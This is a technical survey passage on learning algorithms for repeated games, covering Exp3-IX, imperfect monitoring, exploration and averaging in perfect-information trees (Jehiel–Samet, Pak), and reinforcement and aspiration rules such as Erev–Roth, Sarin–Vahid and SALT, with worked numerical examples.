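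For two actions and 10,000 rounds, Neu's formula gives γ ≈ 0.0042 and a learning rate of twice that. When the player in the earlier example draws B, which has probability 1/80,000, the estimated loss is about 72 instead of 24,000. The weight of B falls by a little under half, instead of by a factor of about e^200 with the ordinary estimate. The new estimate is biased, because its expected value is p/(p + γ) times the true loss. For an action with probability 1/2, it is less than 1% too low on average. For a very rare action, it is far too low on average, which makes the action look better than it is and encourages the player to try it again.

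Neu's proof that the estimated totals are reliable is short. The new estimate, multiplied by 2γ, is at most ln(1 + 2γ × ordinary estimate). Since the ordinary estimate is unbiased,

expected value of exp(2γ × new estimate) ≤ 1 + 2γ × loss ≤ exp(2γ × loss)

So exp(2γ × (estimated total − true total)) starts at 1, and its expected next value, given the past, is never more than its current value. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an action's estimated total exceeds its true total by more than ln(1/δ)/(2γ) is at most δ. The argument holds even if each loss depends on all earlier draws, so it covers reactive opponents.

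The table compares the regret bounds for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

| Rule | Feedback | Bound on expected regret | Bound that holds with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | Full | 59 | 211 |
| Exp3, 1995 analysis | Own payoff | 1,232 | |
| Exp3, 2002 analysis | Own payoff | 310 | |
| Exp3 with losses, no exploration | Own payoff | 167 | |
| Exp3.P | Own payoff | | 2,880 |
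| Exp3-IX, tuned for 99% | Own payoff | | 921 |

Neu also gives a version of Exp3-IX that needs neither T nor δ. Its bound holds for every T and for every δ:

regret ≤ 4√(KT ln K) + (2√(KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ

As under full feedback, setting δ = 1/T² and applying the Borel–Cantelli lemma shows that the player secures v almost surely. But this guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With two actions, the allowance is still about 0.013 per round after 100 million rounds, whereas under full feedback it is below 0.005 after one million.

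### Between own payoffs and full feedback

Neu took implicit exploration from earlier joint work with Kocák, Valko and Munos on players who sometimes also see what other actions would have paid. In this setting, the player divides each observed loss by γ plus the probability of observing it, rather than the probability of choosing the action. *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (2026) adjusts γ and the learning rate during play, based on how much the player has observed.

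K in the bound is then replaced by the size of the largest set of actions in which no action reveals the payoff of another. This size is K if the player sees only the payoff of the action it played, and 1 if it sees the payoffs of all actions. If 100 actions fall into five groups, and playing one action reveals the payoffs of its whole group, regret grows like √(5T) instead of √(100T), apart from logarithmic factors.

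### When players cannot see their own payoffs

Sometimes a player does not learn its own payoff, only a signal related to what happened. If it doesn't know the game either, it may be unable to guarantee v. Suppose action A always gives a payoff of 1 and B always gives 0, or the other way round, and the signals are the same in both games. Then v is 1 in both games, but every rule has an expected average payoff of at most 1/2 in one of them.

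A player who knows the game can secure v without any feedback by repeating a maxmin strategy. The open question is how much more it can guarantee when the opponent plays badly. Aldo Rustichini answered this in 1999. Let q be the frequencies of the opponent's actual moves. Some other frequencies q′ may produce exactly the same signals, whatever the player does. Rustichini's benchmark is the highest payoff that one mixed strategy can secure against all of these possibilities:

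max over p of ( min over q′ with the same signals as q of u(p, q′) )

The benchmark is never below v, because the minimum covers only some of the opponent's strategies. It equals v if the signals reveal nothing and the payoff of the best reply to q if they reveal q completely. Rustichini proved that a player can attain the benchmark in the long run but gave no explicit algorithm. Mannor and Shimkin's *On-line Learning with Imperfect Monitoring* gave one in 2003 for games in which only the opponent's moves affect the signals.

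In one of their examples, a computer sends data over one of three links, only one of which works in each round. It earns 1 if it picks the working link, so v is 1/3. It never learns whether the data arrived, but the network sends it a signal. The signal is "a" when link 1 works, "b" when link 3 works, and either with equal probability when link 2 works.

If "a" appears in 10% of rounds, link 3 must work in at least 80% of all rounds, so always using link 3 secures 0.8. If "a" appears in half of the rounds, link 2 might always work, or links 1 and 3 might each work half of the time. The best reply would earn 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Suppose the first case holds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The expected payoff of any rule is then at most 1/3 per round, while that of the best single link in hindsight is 2/3. Average regret therefore cannot vanish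 in this game, but the player still gets v.

Mannor and Shimkin's algorithm keeps the same mixed strategy for a block of rounds, as Baños's does. After each block, it estimates its payoff as the lowest one consistent with the signals, and uses Blackwell's approachability rule to bring the average of these estimates up to the benchmark. In the long run, the true average payoff is almost surely no lower than the average of the estimates.

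The problem is harder when the player's own action affects what it learns. In another of Mannor and Shimkin's examples, treatment 1 cures only disease A and treatment 2 cures only disease B, and the doctor can see whether treatment 2 worked but not whether treatment 1 did. For such games, they give an algorithm with a weaker benchmark, which is still never below v. If the opponent has only one most damaging strategy, the benchmark is above v whenever the signals rule that strategy out.

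This doctor can do better by exploring. Every use of treatment 2 reveals the disease, and therefore what both treatments would have achieved. If the doctor gives treatment 2 to a randomly chosen share of the patients, about 1/T^(1/3), and divides the results by that share, regret is of order T^(2/3). Average regret still goes to zero, but more slowly than the 1/√T rate that Exp3 achieves when every action reveals its own payoff.

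## 2000 to 2005: exploring and averaging in games where players move in turn

Exp3 keeps one weight for each of the player's actions. In a game like chess, where the players move in turn, an action is a plan that specifies a move for every position the player might face. Suppose the learner picks one of ten moves, the opponent answers with one of ten, and the learner picks one of ten again. Even if we ignore positions that the learner's first move rules out, there are 10 × 10^10 plans, or 100 billion. A regret bound of order √(KT) is useless with so many actions.

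The same learner has only 1,010 single moves, ten at the start and ten in each of 100 later positions. In *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, Jehiel and Samet (2000) therefore studied a player who learns about moves instead of plans. They took the idea from artificial intelligence, where as early as 1955 Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program that learned from experience. Programmers had used similar procedures ever since, but Jehiel and Samet knew of no proofs that these procedures converge.

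### The tree and the valuations

The stage game is now a finite tree. Each round starts at the root. At each position one player chooses a move, and the round continues until it reaches an end point, which determines everyone's payoff. The game has perfect information, so whoever moves knows all earlier moves in the round.

The learner gives each of its moves a number, called a valuation. One rule chooses moves based on the valuations, and another revises the valuations after each round. All valuations can start equal. The learner has to recognise a position when its turn comes, see which moves it has there, and observe its payoff at the end of the round. It doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance, the rest of the tree or how many opponents it has. But it has more information than Exp3's player, because the position shows the opponents' moves so far in the round.

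Someone who knew the tree could find v by working backwards. The value of an end point is the learner's payoff there. At any other position, the value is the highest among the possible next positions if the learner moves, and the lowest if an opponent moves. The value of the root is v.

### Win-lose games

The simplest pair of rules is for games in which the learner's payoff is always 1 (a win) or 0 (a loss). At each position, the learner picks the move with the highest valuation and breaks ties at random. After the round, it replaces the valuation of every move it made with the payoff it received. Jehiel and Samet prove in their first theorem that if the learner has a strategy that guarantees a win in the stage game, and no initial valuation is negative, then the learner almost surely wins every round from some point on, whatever the opponents do.

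In their example, the learner chooses L or R. R wins, while after L the opponent decides whether the learner wins. Both valuations start at 0. Once the learner picks R, R's valuation becomes 1 while L's is 0, so the learner picks R forever. If it picks L and wins, it stays with L until the opponent makes it lose, and then both valuations are 0 again. Each loss therefore requires a separate pick of L while both valuations are 0, when the learner is equally likely to pick R. The expected number of losses in the entire repeated game is thus at most one, and the probability of ten or more is at most 1/1,024.

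The theorem sets no limit on when the last loss comes, because the opponent can let L win a million times before making it lose. The learner may also never discover the winning strategy. If the opponent always lets L win, the learner has an even chance of playing L forever.

The proof is by induction on the depth of the tree, the length of its longest path. Each move at the root leads to a smaller game, called a branch. If an opponent moves first, the learner can guarantee a win in every branch. By the induction hypothesis, it eventually always wins in each branch that keeps recurring, and the other branches are eventually no longer played.

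If the learner moves first, at least one branch has a guaranteed win. As long as the set of root moves with a positive valuation isn't empty, the learner picks from it. The chosen move stays in the set after a win and leaves it after a loss, and no other move enters. Either the set eventually stops changing and the learner always wins from then on, or the set becomes empty infinitely often. Whenever it is empty and all root valuations are 0, the learner picks at random, so in the second case it almost surely enters the branch with the guaranteed win infinitely often. By the induction hypothesis, it eventually wins every time it enters that branch. The valuation of that move then stays at 1, so the set can't be empty again.

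Negative initial valuations would break this argument. If R starts at −1 and L at 0, an opponent who always makes L lose keeps the learner on L forever.

The theorem can also cover games with more than two payoffs if the learner knows v. In chess, at least one side has a strategy that never loses. If that side counts a draw as a win, from some round on it never loses. In other games, a learner can count every payoff of at least v as a win and all others as losses, and it will eventually get at least v in every round. A learner who doesn't know v has to use the payoffs themselves.

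### More than two payoffs

Jehiel and Samet illustrate the resulting problem with a game that has no opponent. The learner first chooses L or R. R gives a payoff of 2. After L, the learner chooses between a, which gives 10, and b, which gives −10. The learner can always get 10, so v = 10.

Suppose all valuations start at 0. With probability 1/2 the learner picks R in the first round, which raises R's valuation to 2. L's stays at 0, so the learner never picks L. With probability 1/4 it picks L and then b, L's valuation falls to −10, and the learner picks R from then on. It finds a and earns 10 in every round only in the remaining quarter of cases. Starting with high valuations is worse. If they all start at 20, the learner always tries b eventually, and a single payoff of −10 keeps it away from L for good.

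If every player uses these two rules, and no player gets the same payoff at two end points, play almost surely settles on a single end point. But for every end point, however bad for the players, some initial valuations lead to it.

An obvious remedy is to explore. With probability 1 − δ, the learner picks a move with the highest valuation at its current position, and with probability δ it chooses at random from all available moves. If there are two moves, it picks the less valued one with probability δ/2.

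Exploration alone isn't enough, though. Let δ be 0.02, and suppose the learner has already tried a and b, so that their valuations are 10 and −10. While L's valuation is 10, the learner picks L and then b with probability 0.99 × 0.01, and L's valuation drops to −10. While it is −10, the learner picks L and then a with probability 0.01 × 0.99, and L's valuation returns to 10. The two situations are therefore equally common, and each lasts about 100 rounds. The learner earns mostly 10 in the first and mostly 2 in the second, for an average of 5.9. Jehiel and Samet note that exploring with overwriting can also fail in win-lose games, even if the learner has a winning strategy.

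The second remedy is to value each move at its average payoff over all the rounds in which the learner made it. With δ = 0.02, the average for L approaches 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far above R's 2. The learner's long-run payoff is then 0.99 × 9.8 + 0.01 × 2, or about 9.72. The learner needs both remedies in this game, as the long-run payoffs below show for valuations that start at 0.

| | Overwriting | Averaging |
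|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 2 with probability 3/4, 10 with probability 1/4 | 2 with probability 3/4, 10 with probability 1/4 |
| Exploration with δ = 0.02 | 5.9 | 9.72 |

The main theorem for a single learner shows that this combination works in every finite game with perfect information. For every ε > 0 there is a δ_0 > 0 such that, if 0 < δ < δ_0, the lower limit of the learner's average payoff is almost surely above v − ε, whatever the opponents do.

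### The proof

This proof also uses induction on the depth of the tree. In a tree with no moves, the payoff is fixed, so the theorem holds. Suppose the theorem holds for every branch, and let v_j be the maxmin payoff of branch j.

Play reaches a branch only in some rounds, and the opponents' behaviour there can depend on what happened elsewhere, so a branch is not quite a repeated game. Jehiel and Samet therefore prove the theorem for a wider class of games, in which the players learn a random state before each round and the state can depend on the whole history. When the theorem is applied to one branch, the state includes everything that happens between visits to it. The learner's valuations inside a branch change only in rounds that reach it, so the learner plays the branch as if it were a separate repeated game.

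If an opponent moves first, v is the lowest of the v_j. The learner's overall average is a weighted average of its averages in each branch. In every branch that play reaches infinitely often, the average eventually stays above v_j − ε, which is at least v − ε. The weight of any branch that play reaches only finitely often tends to zero, so the learner doesn't need to know anything about a branch that the opponent avoids.

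If the learner moves first, v is the highest of the v_j, and the learner has to find a branch j with v_j = v. Let M be the lowest payoff in the game.

1. If there are k moves at the root, the learner picks each with probability at least δ/k in every round, whatever has happened before. Every branch therefore recurs infinitely often, almost surely.
2. The induction hypothesis then applies to every branch. The average for the best one eventually stays above v − ε/4, and so does the highest valuation at the root.
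3. Call a round good if the average for the chosen root move, including that round's payoff, is above v − ε/2. Once the learner has made every root move many times, a single payoff changes an average by less than ε/4. Picking the move with the highest valuation then makes the round good, so each round is good with probability at least 1 − δ, given the past.
4. The lower limit of the share of good rounds is therefore at least 1 − δ, almost surely.
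5. Take any root move and the last good round so far in which the learner made it. Up to that round, the move's payoffs averaged more than v − ε/2. Since then, the learner has made the move only in rounds that were not good, and each of these paid at least M.

Adding up step 5 over all root moves shows that the average payoff is at least v − ε/2 times the share of good rounds, plus M times the share of the others. In the long run, this is at least

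(1 − δ)(v − ε/2) + δM

which is above v − ε if δ is small enough.

Without step 1 the proof would fail, because the induction hypothesis applies only to branches that keep recurring. The learner who never explored got stuck at 2 because a branch stopped recurring.

Step 4 uses the strong law for martingales, which Jehiel and Samet cite as the stability theorem from a textbook by Michel Loève. Pak (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, gives a short proof for bounded random variables X_1, X_2, …. Pak takes the difference between each X_t and its expected value given the past, divides it by t, and adds up the results. The sums form a martingale whose variance stays bounded, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so they converge. The average of the undivided differences then tends to zero by Kronecker's lemma.

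Step 5 deals with opponents who react. As with Baños's rules, an opponent can make a bad choice look good only by giving the player high payoffs for it. Here the opponent can later take back roughly what it gave, plus whatever it can take in rounds when the player explores.

### How much exploration the guarantee allows

Solving the final inequality for δ gives the threshold for a game in which the learner makes a single decision:

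δ < (ε/2) / (v − ε/2 − M)

If v is 10, the worst payoff is −10 and ε is 1, then δ must be below 0.5/19.5, or about 0.026. The lower the worst payoff, the less the learner may explore. With a worst payoff of −1,000, the limit would be about 0.0005.

Deeper trees require a lower δ because step 2 needs each branch to come within ε/4 of its own maxmin payoff, so each further decision by the learner on the same path divides the permitted error by four. In the game with payoffs 10, −10 and 2, the decision between a and b must meet the condition with ε = 1/4, which requires δ below about 0.0063. This limit is conservative, since the long-run payoff in that game is 10 − 14δ + 5δ², which stays above 9 for any δ up to about 0.073.

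A learner who doesn't know the game needs at least bounds on the payoffs and on the depth of the tree to work out the threshold. Choosing a tiny δ to be safe makes learning slow. Suppose the learner makes up to three decisions in a row, each time choosing to stop or go on. Stopping pays 3 at the first decision, 2 at the second and 1 at the third, and going on all three times pays 10. Suppose also that early results have led the learner to favour stopping at every decision. With δ = 0.02, it then goes on all three times with probability 0.01³ per round, so it needs a million rounds on average to discover the payoff of 10. The theorem guarantees that the learner eventually finds this payoff, but gives no rate.

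### Why the players must move in turn

In a tree with perfect information, the learner can secure v with a pure strategy by always moving to the position with the highest value. Randomising can't secure more, because the opponents can hold the learner to v by always moving to the position with the lowest value. The pure maxmin payoff therefore equals v. The minmax payoff also equals v, even with several independent opponents, because they don't need to randomise or coordinate secretly. A gap like the one between 1/2 and 3/4 in the L-or-R game can't arise when everyone sees the earlier moves.

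Exploring and averaging work in these games because it doesn't matter if opponents can predict the learner's moves. An opponent who moves later sees the learner's move anyway, and one who moves earlier reveals their own move before the learner chooses.

When both players move at once, as in matching pennies, a predictable learner can earn much less than v. Suppose the learner keeps an average payoff for heads and another for tails, and picks the side with the higher average except when it explores, which it does with probability δ. The opponent can compute both averages, so it shows the side with the lower one. The learner then earns 1 only if it explores and picks that side, which has probability δ/2. Except in rounds where the averages are tied, its expected payoff is therefore δ/2, while v is 1/2. With δ = 0.02, the learner earns about 100 points in 10,000 rounds, compared with 5,000 for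 the even mix. Reducing δ lowers its payoff here, although it brings the learner closer to v in games where players move in turn.

The proof still applies to simultaneous moves if we replace v with the pure maxmin payoff, because an action's average payoff is never below its worst payoff. In matching pennies the pure maxmin payoff is 0, so the guarantee is useless. It is more useful in zero-sum games with a pure-strategy equilibrium, where the pure maxmin payoff equals v, as Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*. In other simultaneous-move games, whether a simple exploring learner can reach v depends on how it randomises.

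### When every player learns this way

A learner can get more than v if the other players are also learning. Pak uses a game in which player 1 first chooses whether to stay out or go in. If player 1 goes in, player 2 chooses left or right, and then player 1 chooses up or down.

| Moves | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 3 | 7 |
| In, left, up | 4 | 9 |
| In, left, down | 2 | 6 |
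| In, right, up | 1 | 8 |
| In, right, down | 0 | 5 |

Player 1 can guarantee only 3, by staying out, because a hostile player 2 would answer "in" with "right". Player 2 can guarantee only 6. But if both players want high payoffs for themselves, player 1 chooses up at the end. Player 2 therefore gets 9 from left and 8 from right and chooses left, so player 1 gets 4 by going in. These choices form the game's perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every smaller game that starts at a later position.

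Jehiel and Samet prove that if the perfect equilibrium is unique and all players explore and average with the same small enough δ, then almost surely there is a round after which the player whose turn it is at any position picks the equilibrium move with probability 1 − δ and explores with probability δ. In Pak's game, the players end up with nearly 4 and nearly 9.

The proof works backwards from the end of the tree. Since every player explores, play reaches every position infinitely often. At the last decisions each move has a fixed payoff, so the players learn which is best. One step earlier, the players who move later nearly always follow the equilibrium, so the average payoff of each move ends up close to its equilibrium payoff. If δ is small compared with the gap between the payoffs of the best and second-best moves, the best move ends up with the highest average.

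In Pak's game, when both players explore at rate δ, the average payoff for going in approaches 4 − 2.5δ + δ²/4. This is above 3 when δ is below about 0.42. At δ = 0.5 it is only about 2.8, because later exploration too often leads to bad end points, so player 1 learns to stay out.

The players reach the equilibrium without knowing one another's payoffs or trying to predict one another's moves, but only if all of them learn in this way. A player who is alone in doing so can guarantee only v. The abstract of the version published under the same title in the *Journal of Economic Theory* (Jehiel and Samet, 2005) also gives this result.

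### Exploration that dies out

Pak objected to a constant δ. A player who has played a game a million times should experiment less than a beginner, and a small δ gives good results in the long run but makes learning slow at the start.

Pak's players always pick the move with the highest valuation, but each valuation contains a random error that shrinks as the player gains experience with the move. In one version, the valuation is the move's average payoff plus a fresh random number divided by the number of times the player has made the move. The random number can be arbitrarily high. If a player stopped making some move, its error would stop shrinking, while the errors of the moves in use would fade. The neglected move's chance of having the highest valuation would then never fall to zero, so the player would eventually make it again. Players therefore keep making every move forever, as step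 1 of Jehiel and Samet's proof requires, but they explore less and less often.

Another version, which Pak calls simple recollection, uses random draws instead of averages. Each move has an urn that initially contains one wild card, which stands for a random number. Whenever the player makes the move, the payoff goes into the urn on a new card. To value a move, the player draws a card from its urn, uses the number on it and puts the card back. Suppose that one move always pays 10 and another always pays 2, and that the random numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Over 10,000 rounds, the player makes the worse move about 56 times, and over a million rounds about 560 times. With a constant δ of 0.02, the numbers are about 100 and 10,000.

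Suppose all players learn by rules of this kind, and no player is indifferent between two end points unless everyone is. Then the probability that they play a perfect equilibrium path tends to 1. The share of rounds in which they do so also tends to 1, almost surely. They still depart from such paths infinitely often, because they play every move infinitely often.

Pak simulated 1,000 three-player games for 2,000 rounds each. The payoffs were random, and each player chose once per round between two moves. Both of Pak's rules overtook averaging with constant exploration. Simple recollection, which started out more randomly, overtook it before round 400. Over the 2,000 rounds, averaging did worse with an exploration rate of 0.01 than with a rate of 0.1, although the lower rate does better in the long run. Averaging without exploration got stuck on inferior moves.

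Pak's convergence theorem assumes that everyone learns in this way, so it doesn't show that the rules protect a player who uses them alone. The version with averages does protect such a player, because at each of the learner's positions that keeps recurring, the learner keeps trying every move and the errors fade. The share of good rounds in Jehiel and Samet's proof therefore tends to 1 instead of 1 − δ, and the lower limit of the average payoff is almost surely at least v, with no ε and no threshold to choose.

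Simple recollection does not guarantee the maxmin payoff v. In a version of the earlier game with payoffs 10, −10 and 2, an opponent chooses between 10 and −10 after L, so v = 2. If the opponent chooses 10 with probability 0.3 and −10 otherwise, then in the long run about 30% of the cards in L's urn are marked 10. The learner therefore picks L in about 30% of rounds and loses 4 on average each time, so its overall average is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.2. A learner who averages would value L at about −4 and avoid it. Recollection works when everyone learns because the payoffs that follow each move then become nearly constant, but a hostile opponent can keep them varied.

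Exploration could also decline with the number of rounds instead of with experience of each move. Pak and Xu (2016) point out a drawback in *Generalized reinforcement learning in perfect-information games*, a later and more general version of Pak's work. If the exploration probability in round t is proportional to 1/√t, a player who first reaches a position in round 1,000 explores it very little, despite knowing nothing about it. The learner with three decisions in a row might never find the payoff of 10, because the probability of making three unpopular choices in one round is of order 1/t^(3/2), and these probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds.

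### Trees too large to revisit

All these guarantees require the learner to reach the same positions many times. Jehiel and Samet note that in chess, nearly every recorded position after the first few moves has occurred only once. They suggest grouping similar moves and giving each group a single valuation, but leave the analysis for later work.

Grouping creates a new difficulty, even for a player with no opponents. In *Learning to Choose with Categories*, Jehiel and Satpathy (2024) study a diner who knows wines only by region and values each region by the average of past experiences. The diner's choices affect which wines enter each average. Suppose a restaurant offers only Bordeaux, only Chianti or both, each with probability 1/3. Either wine is worth 0 when it is the only one offered, but when both are offered, the Bordeaux is worth 10 and the Chianti 6. A diner who prefers Chianti drinks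 it whenever it is offered, so its average is 3. The diner drinks Bordeaux only when there is no Chianti, so Bordeaux's average is 0 and the preference for Chianti persists.

A little exploration doesn't correct the mistake. If the diner picks the less valued wine 1% of the time when both are available, the average for Bordeaux rises only to about 0.1. With other payoffs, Jehiel and Satpathy find that the diner can end up indifferent between regions of different quality, and with three or more categories the valuations can cycle forever.

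## 1995 to 2023: which other simple exploring learners reach the maxmin payoff

A learner that explores and averages secures nearly v when players move in turn, but only about the pure maxmin payoff when they move simultaneously. Economists seeking realistic models of people, and computer scientists designing programs with limited memory or computing time, have proposed other simple rules based on the learner's own payoffs. These rules differ mainly in what makes the learner try something new.

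### Erev and Roth's cumulative reinforcement

In the 1990s, the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth proposed a rule to predict how people behave in laboratory games. The learner gives each action a positive number, its propensity, and plays the action with a probability equal to its share of the total. After playing action a and receiving payoff x, it changes only one number:

new propensity of a = old propensity of a + x − lowest possible payoff

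In matching pennies, a learner with propensities of 3 for heads and 1 for tails shows heads with probability 0.75. If it shows heads and wins, the probability rises to 0.8, while a loss leaves it unchanged. *Predicting How People Play Games* (Sarin and Vahid, 1999) describes how Erev and Roth tested this rule on 12 games that people had played at least 100 times. Even a version with a single adjustable parameter predicted behaviour better than equilibrium theory did.

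The learner explores through the random draw itself. Propensities never fall, and with payoffs between 0 and 1 their total grows by at most 1 per round, so the probability of any action in round t is at least of order 1/t. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so the learner almost surely tries every action infinitely often.

Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if both players in a two-player constant-sum game use this rule, their average payoffs converge to the value of the game. In matching pennies, for example, each player's average payoff converges to 1/2. The players' strategies also converge if the game has a unique equilibrium that is either pure, or mixed with two actions per player. Beggs also studied the rule against opponents who may not use it.

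No opponent can hold this learner below v forever. To see why, let the lowest payoff be 0, let q(a) be the propensity of action a, and let Q be the sum of all propensities, which equals the initial sum plus all payoffs so far. The learner plays a with probability q(a)/Q, and doing so raises ln q(a) by about u(a, b)/q(a). The expected rise is about u(a, b)/Q, however rarely the learner plays a. If we average over actions with the weights of a maxmin strategy, the expected rise is at least about v/Q per round. But no q(a) exceeds Q, so the weighted average of the logarithms is at most ln Q. The errors in this argument almost surely have a finite sum, which gives

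ln Q_T ≥ v × (1/Q_1 + … + 1/Q_T) − C

for some finite C that doesn't depend on T. If the average payoff stayed below some number c < v from some round on, the right side would grow at least as fast as (v/c) ln T, while the left side could grow no faster than ln T. That is impossible, since v/c is greater than 1. The upper limit of the average payoff is therefore at least v, almost surely, against every opponent.

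The lower limit can be much worse. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads for 10,000 rounds and both propensities start at 1. The propensity of heads rises to nearly 10,000, and that of tails stays at 1. If the opponent then switches to tails, the learner at first matches about once in 10,000 rounds. Its average payoff typically drops to about 0.13, some 90,000 rounds into the game, before it starts to recover. After M rounds of heads, recovery takes on the order of M ln M rounds. If the opponent keeps switching sides, and the length of each run is the square of the previous run's length, the average comes close to 0 infinitely often.

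The rule does not guarantee the pure maxmin payoff either. If one action always gives 1/2 and the other alternates between long blocks of 1 and 0, the learner's average payoff can again fall close to 0 infinitely often. Exploration at a rate of 1/t never stops, but it is too rare for the learner to notice changes in time.

### Sarin and Vahid's payoff assessments

Sarin and Vahid, in *Payoff Assessments without Probabilities* (1999), proposed a learner that never randomises. It has an assessment of what each action will pay and always plays the action with the highest one. After receiving payoff x, it updates the assessment of the action it played:

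new assessment = (1 − λ) × old assessment + λx

where λ is between 0 and 1. On the data from the 12 laboratory games, Sarin and Vahid found that this rule did at least as well as Erev and Roth's.

The learner switches actions only when its assessment of the current action falls below that of another, so it does not explore deliberately. Vostroknutov (2007), in *Non-Probabilistic Decision Making with Memory Constraints*, summarises when this leads the learner to settle on the maxmin action, the one with the highest worst payoff. Each initial assessment must lie between the lowest and highest payoffs of its action, and payoffs must be random and independent across rounds. The assessment of the maxmin action then never falls below the pure maxmin payoff. Any other action eventually has a run of low payoffs that takes its assessment below that level, and the learner never plays it again.

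For example, suppose a safe action always gives 1, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1/2, four zeros in a row lower the learner's assessment of the risky action from at most 10 to at most 0.625. The learner then plays the safe action forever and earns 1 per round, although the risky action would earn 9 on average. Sarin (2000), in *Decision rules with bounded memory*, points out that the learner behaves this way because it remembers only bad payoffs from the actions it has abandoned, not because it is cautious.

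Vostroknutov found the same outcome for any way of weighting past payoffs that effectively uses only a bounded number of them. A learner that averages over its entire past and occasionally makes mistakes instead comes to prefer the action with the highest expected payoff. With a long but bounded memory, the learner may never reach the theoretical outcome in practice. For example, a learner that remembers the last 100 payoffs of the risky action switches only when at least 91 of them are zeros, which has a probability of about 10^(−79) for any given 100 payoffs.

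An opponent can prevent the learner from settling by letting another action pay well, but this doesn't harm the learner. Each play of an action changes its assessment by λ times the difference between the payoff and the old assessment. Adding up these changes gives, for each action,

sum of its payoffs = sum of its assessments when played + (final assessment − initial assessment)/λ

The learner always plays the action with the highest assessment, which is at least the assessment of the maxmin action. If that one starts at or above the pure maxmin payoff, it stays there. With K actions, and with payoffs and initial assessments between 0 and 1, it follows that

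total payoff ≥ T × pure maxmin payoff − K/λ

The bound holds in every run against every opponent, including reactive ones. With three actions and λ = 0.1, the learner falls at most 30 points below the pure maxmin total, however long it plays. The learner can meet the condition on initial assessments without knowing the game if it starts every assessment at 1. If an assessment starts too low, the learner may never try a better action. For example, if an action that always pays 0.8 starts with an assessment of 0.3 and one that always pays 0.4 starts at 0.4, the learner never tries the first action.

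Like every deterministic rule, however, this one fails to secure v in matching pennies, and occasional random mistakes hardly help.

### Aspirations that an opponent can manipulate

A still simpler learner remembers only its last action, its last payoff and an aspiration, the payoff it hopes to reach. If the last payoff was at least as high as the aspiration, the learner repeats the action. Otherwise it picks one of its actions at random, with equal probabilities. After each payoff x, it sets

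new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ)x

with λ usually close to 1. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the S-algorithm and study whether it is secure. By "secure" they mean that, with high probability, the long-run average is at least the pure maxmin payoff minus a small ε.

Two S-algorithm learners often find outcomes that are good for both. In one test game, both players earn 100 if they take a risk together, but a player who takes the risk alone earns −125. If both play safe, they earn 50 each, which is also the pure maxmin payoff. Pairs of S-algorithm learners reached 100, while pairs of Exp3 learners earned only 50.

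Against a hostile opponent, the aspiration becomes a weakness. Crandall and Goodrich call the attack pumping and illustrate it with this game:

| | Opponent: a | Opponent: b |
|---|---|---|
| Learner: A | −9 | 4 |
| Learner: B | 3 | 2 |
| Learner: C | 1.8 | 1 |

Always playing B guarantees 2, the pure maxmin payoff. Playing A with probability 1/14 and B otherwise raises the guarantee to v, about 2.14. Suppose the attack starts when the learner is repeating B with an aspiration just below 2.

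1. The opponent plays a once. B pays 3, which lifts the aspiration above 2.
2. The opponent plays b. B pays only 2, so the learner is dissatisfied and starts to search.
3. The opponent plays a again and keeps doing so. Each time the learner tries A, it receives −9 and its aspiration drops.
4. If the aspiration falls to 1.8 before the learner returns to B, and the learner then tries C before B, it is satisfied with C. The opponent goes on playing a, and the learner earns 1.8 forever.

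With λ = 0.99, two tries of A are enough to lower the aspiration to 1.8, and the attack works about one time in eight. With λ = 0.999, it takes 19 tries and works about one time in a million. But if the learner returns to B before then, the opponent can start again, so a high λ only delays the result. Crandall and Goodrich ran the S-algorithm in this game against a less sophisticated opponent, WoLF-PHC, a learning program that gradually shifts its probabilities towards actions with better results. It learned to exploit the S-algorithm when λ was 0.99, but not when λ was 0.999.

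### SALT adds trembles and a safe fallback

Crandall and Goodrich repaired the rule with SALT, the "S-algorithm with Learned Trembles". The learner first plays at random to estimate the worst payoff of each action, and updates these estimates throughout the game. It divides the rest of play into epochs. Each epoch begins with a tremble, which changes the aspiration.

If the new aspiration is at or below the estimated pure maxmin payoff, the learner plays the maxmin action for the whole epoch. Otherwise, it follows the S-algorithm from that aspiration. At the end of the epoch, it records its average payoff. To predict an aspiration's payoff, it averages the payoffs from past epochs, giving more weight to long epochs and to those that started from similar aspirations. Over time, it chooses the aspirations with the best predictions increasingly reliably. Trembles also become rarer. After n epochs,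 the probability of a tremble is at most 1/(a + bn), where a and b are constants, and it is much lower when the learner's current aspiration is above the payoff it expects from trembling.

The security proof compares epochs. An epoch that starts at the pure maxmin payoff earns at least that much. If opponents exploit the learner after it trembles to higher values, the predictions for those values fall below the pure maxmin payoff. Since the probability of choosing an inferior value tends to zero, the learner eventually plays its maxmin action whenever it would otherwise be exploited. The proof is a few lines long and assumes that predictions fall for exploited values, that the learner trembles to the maxmin level at least once, and that the probability of an inferior choice tends to zero. Crandall and Goodrich chose the formulas to meet these assumptions.

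SALT's theorem concerns the pure maxmin payoff, not v. Crandall and Goodrich knew that Exp3 secures more, but suspected that this prevents a learner from cooperating. In 50 random zero-sum games with five actions per player and payoffs between −8 and 8, SALT earned slightly negative averages against Exp3 and WoLF-PHC. These were closer to the average v than to the average pure maxmin payoff, so SALT did better than its guarantee. Crandall and Goodrich suggest using a rule such as Exp3 as the fallback instead of the maxmin action. Another of their rules, M-Qubed, secures v, but it has to see the other players' actions. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) prove its security for all games of this kind.

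### Bounded inductive rationality: hypotheses that bid

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask what it means to choose rationally without unlimited computing power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 0.6 and the value of a distant binary digit of π. If it cannot predict such digits better than chance, it should learn to take the 0.6.

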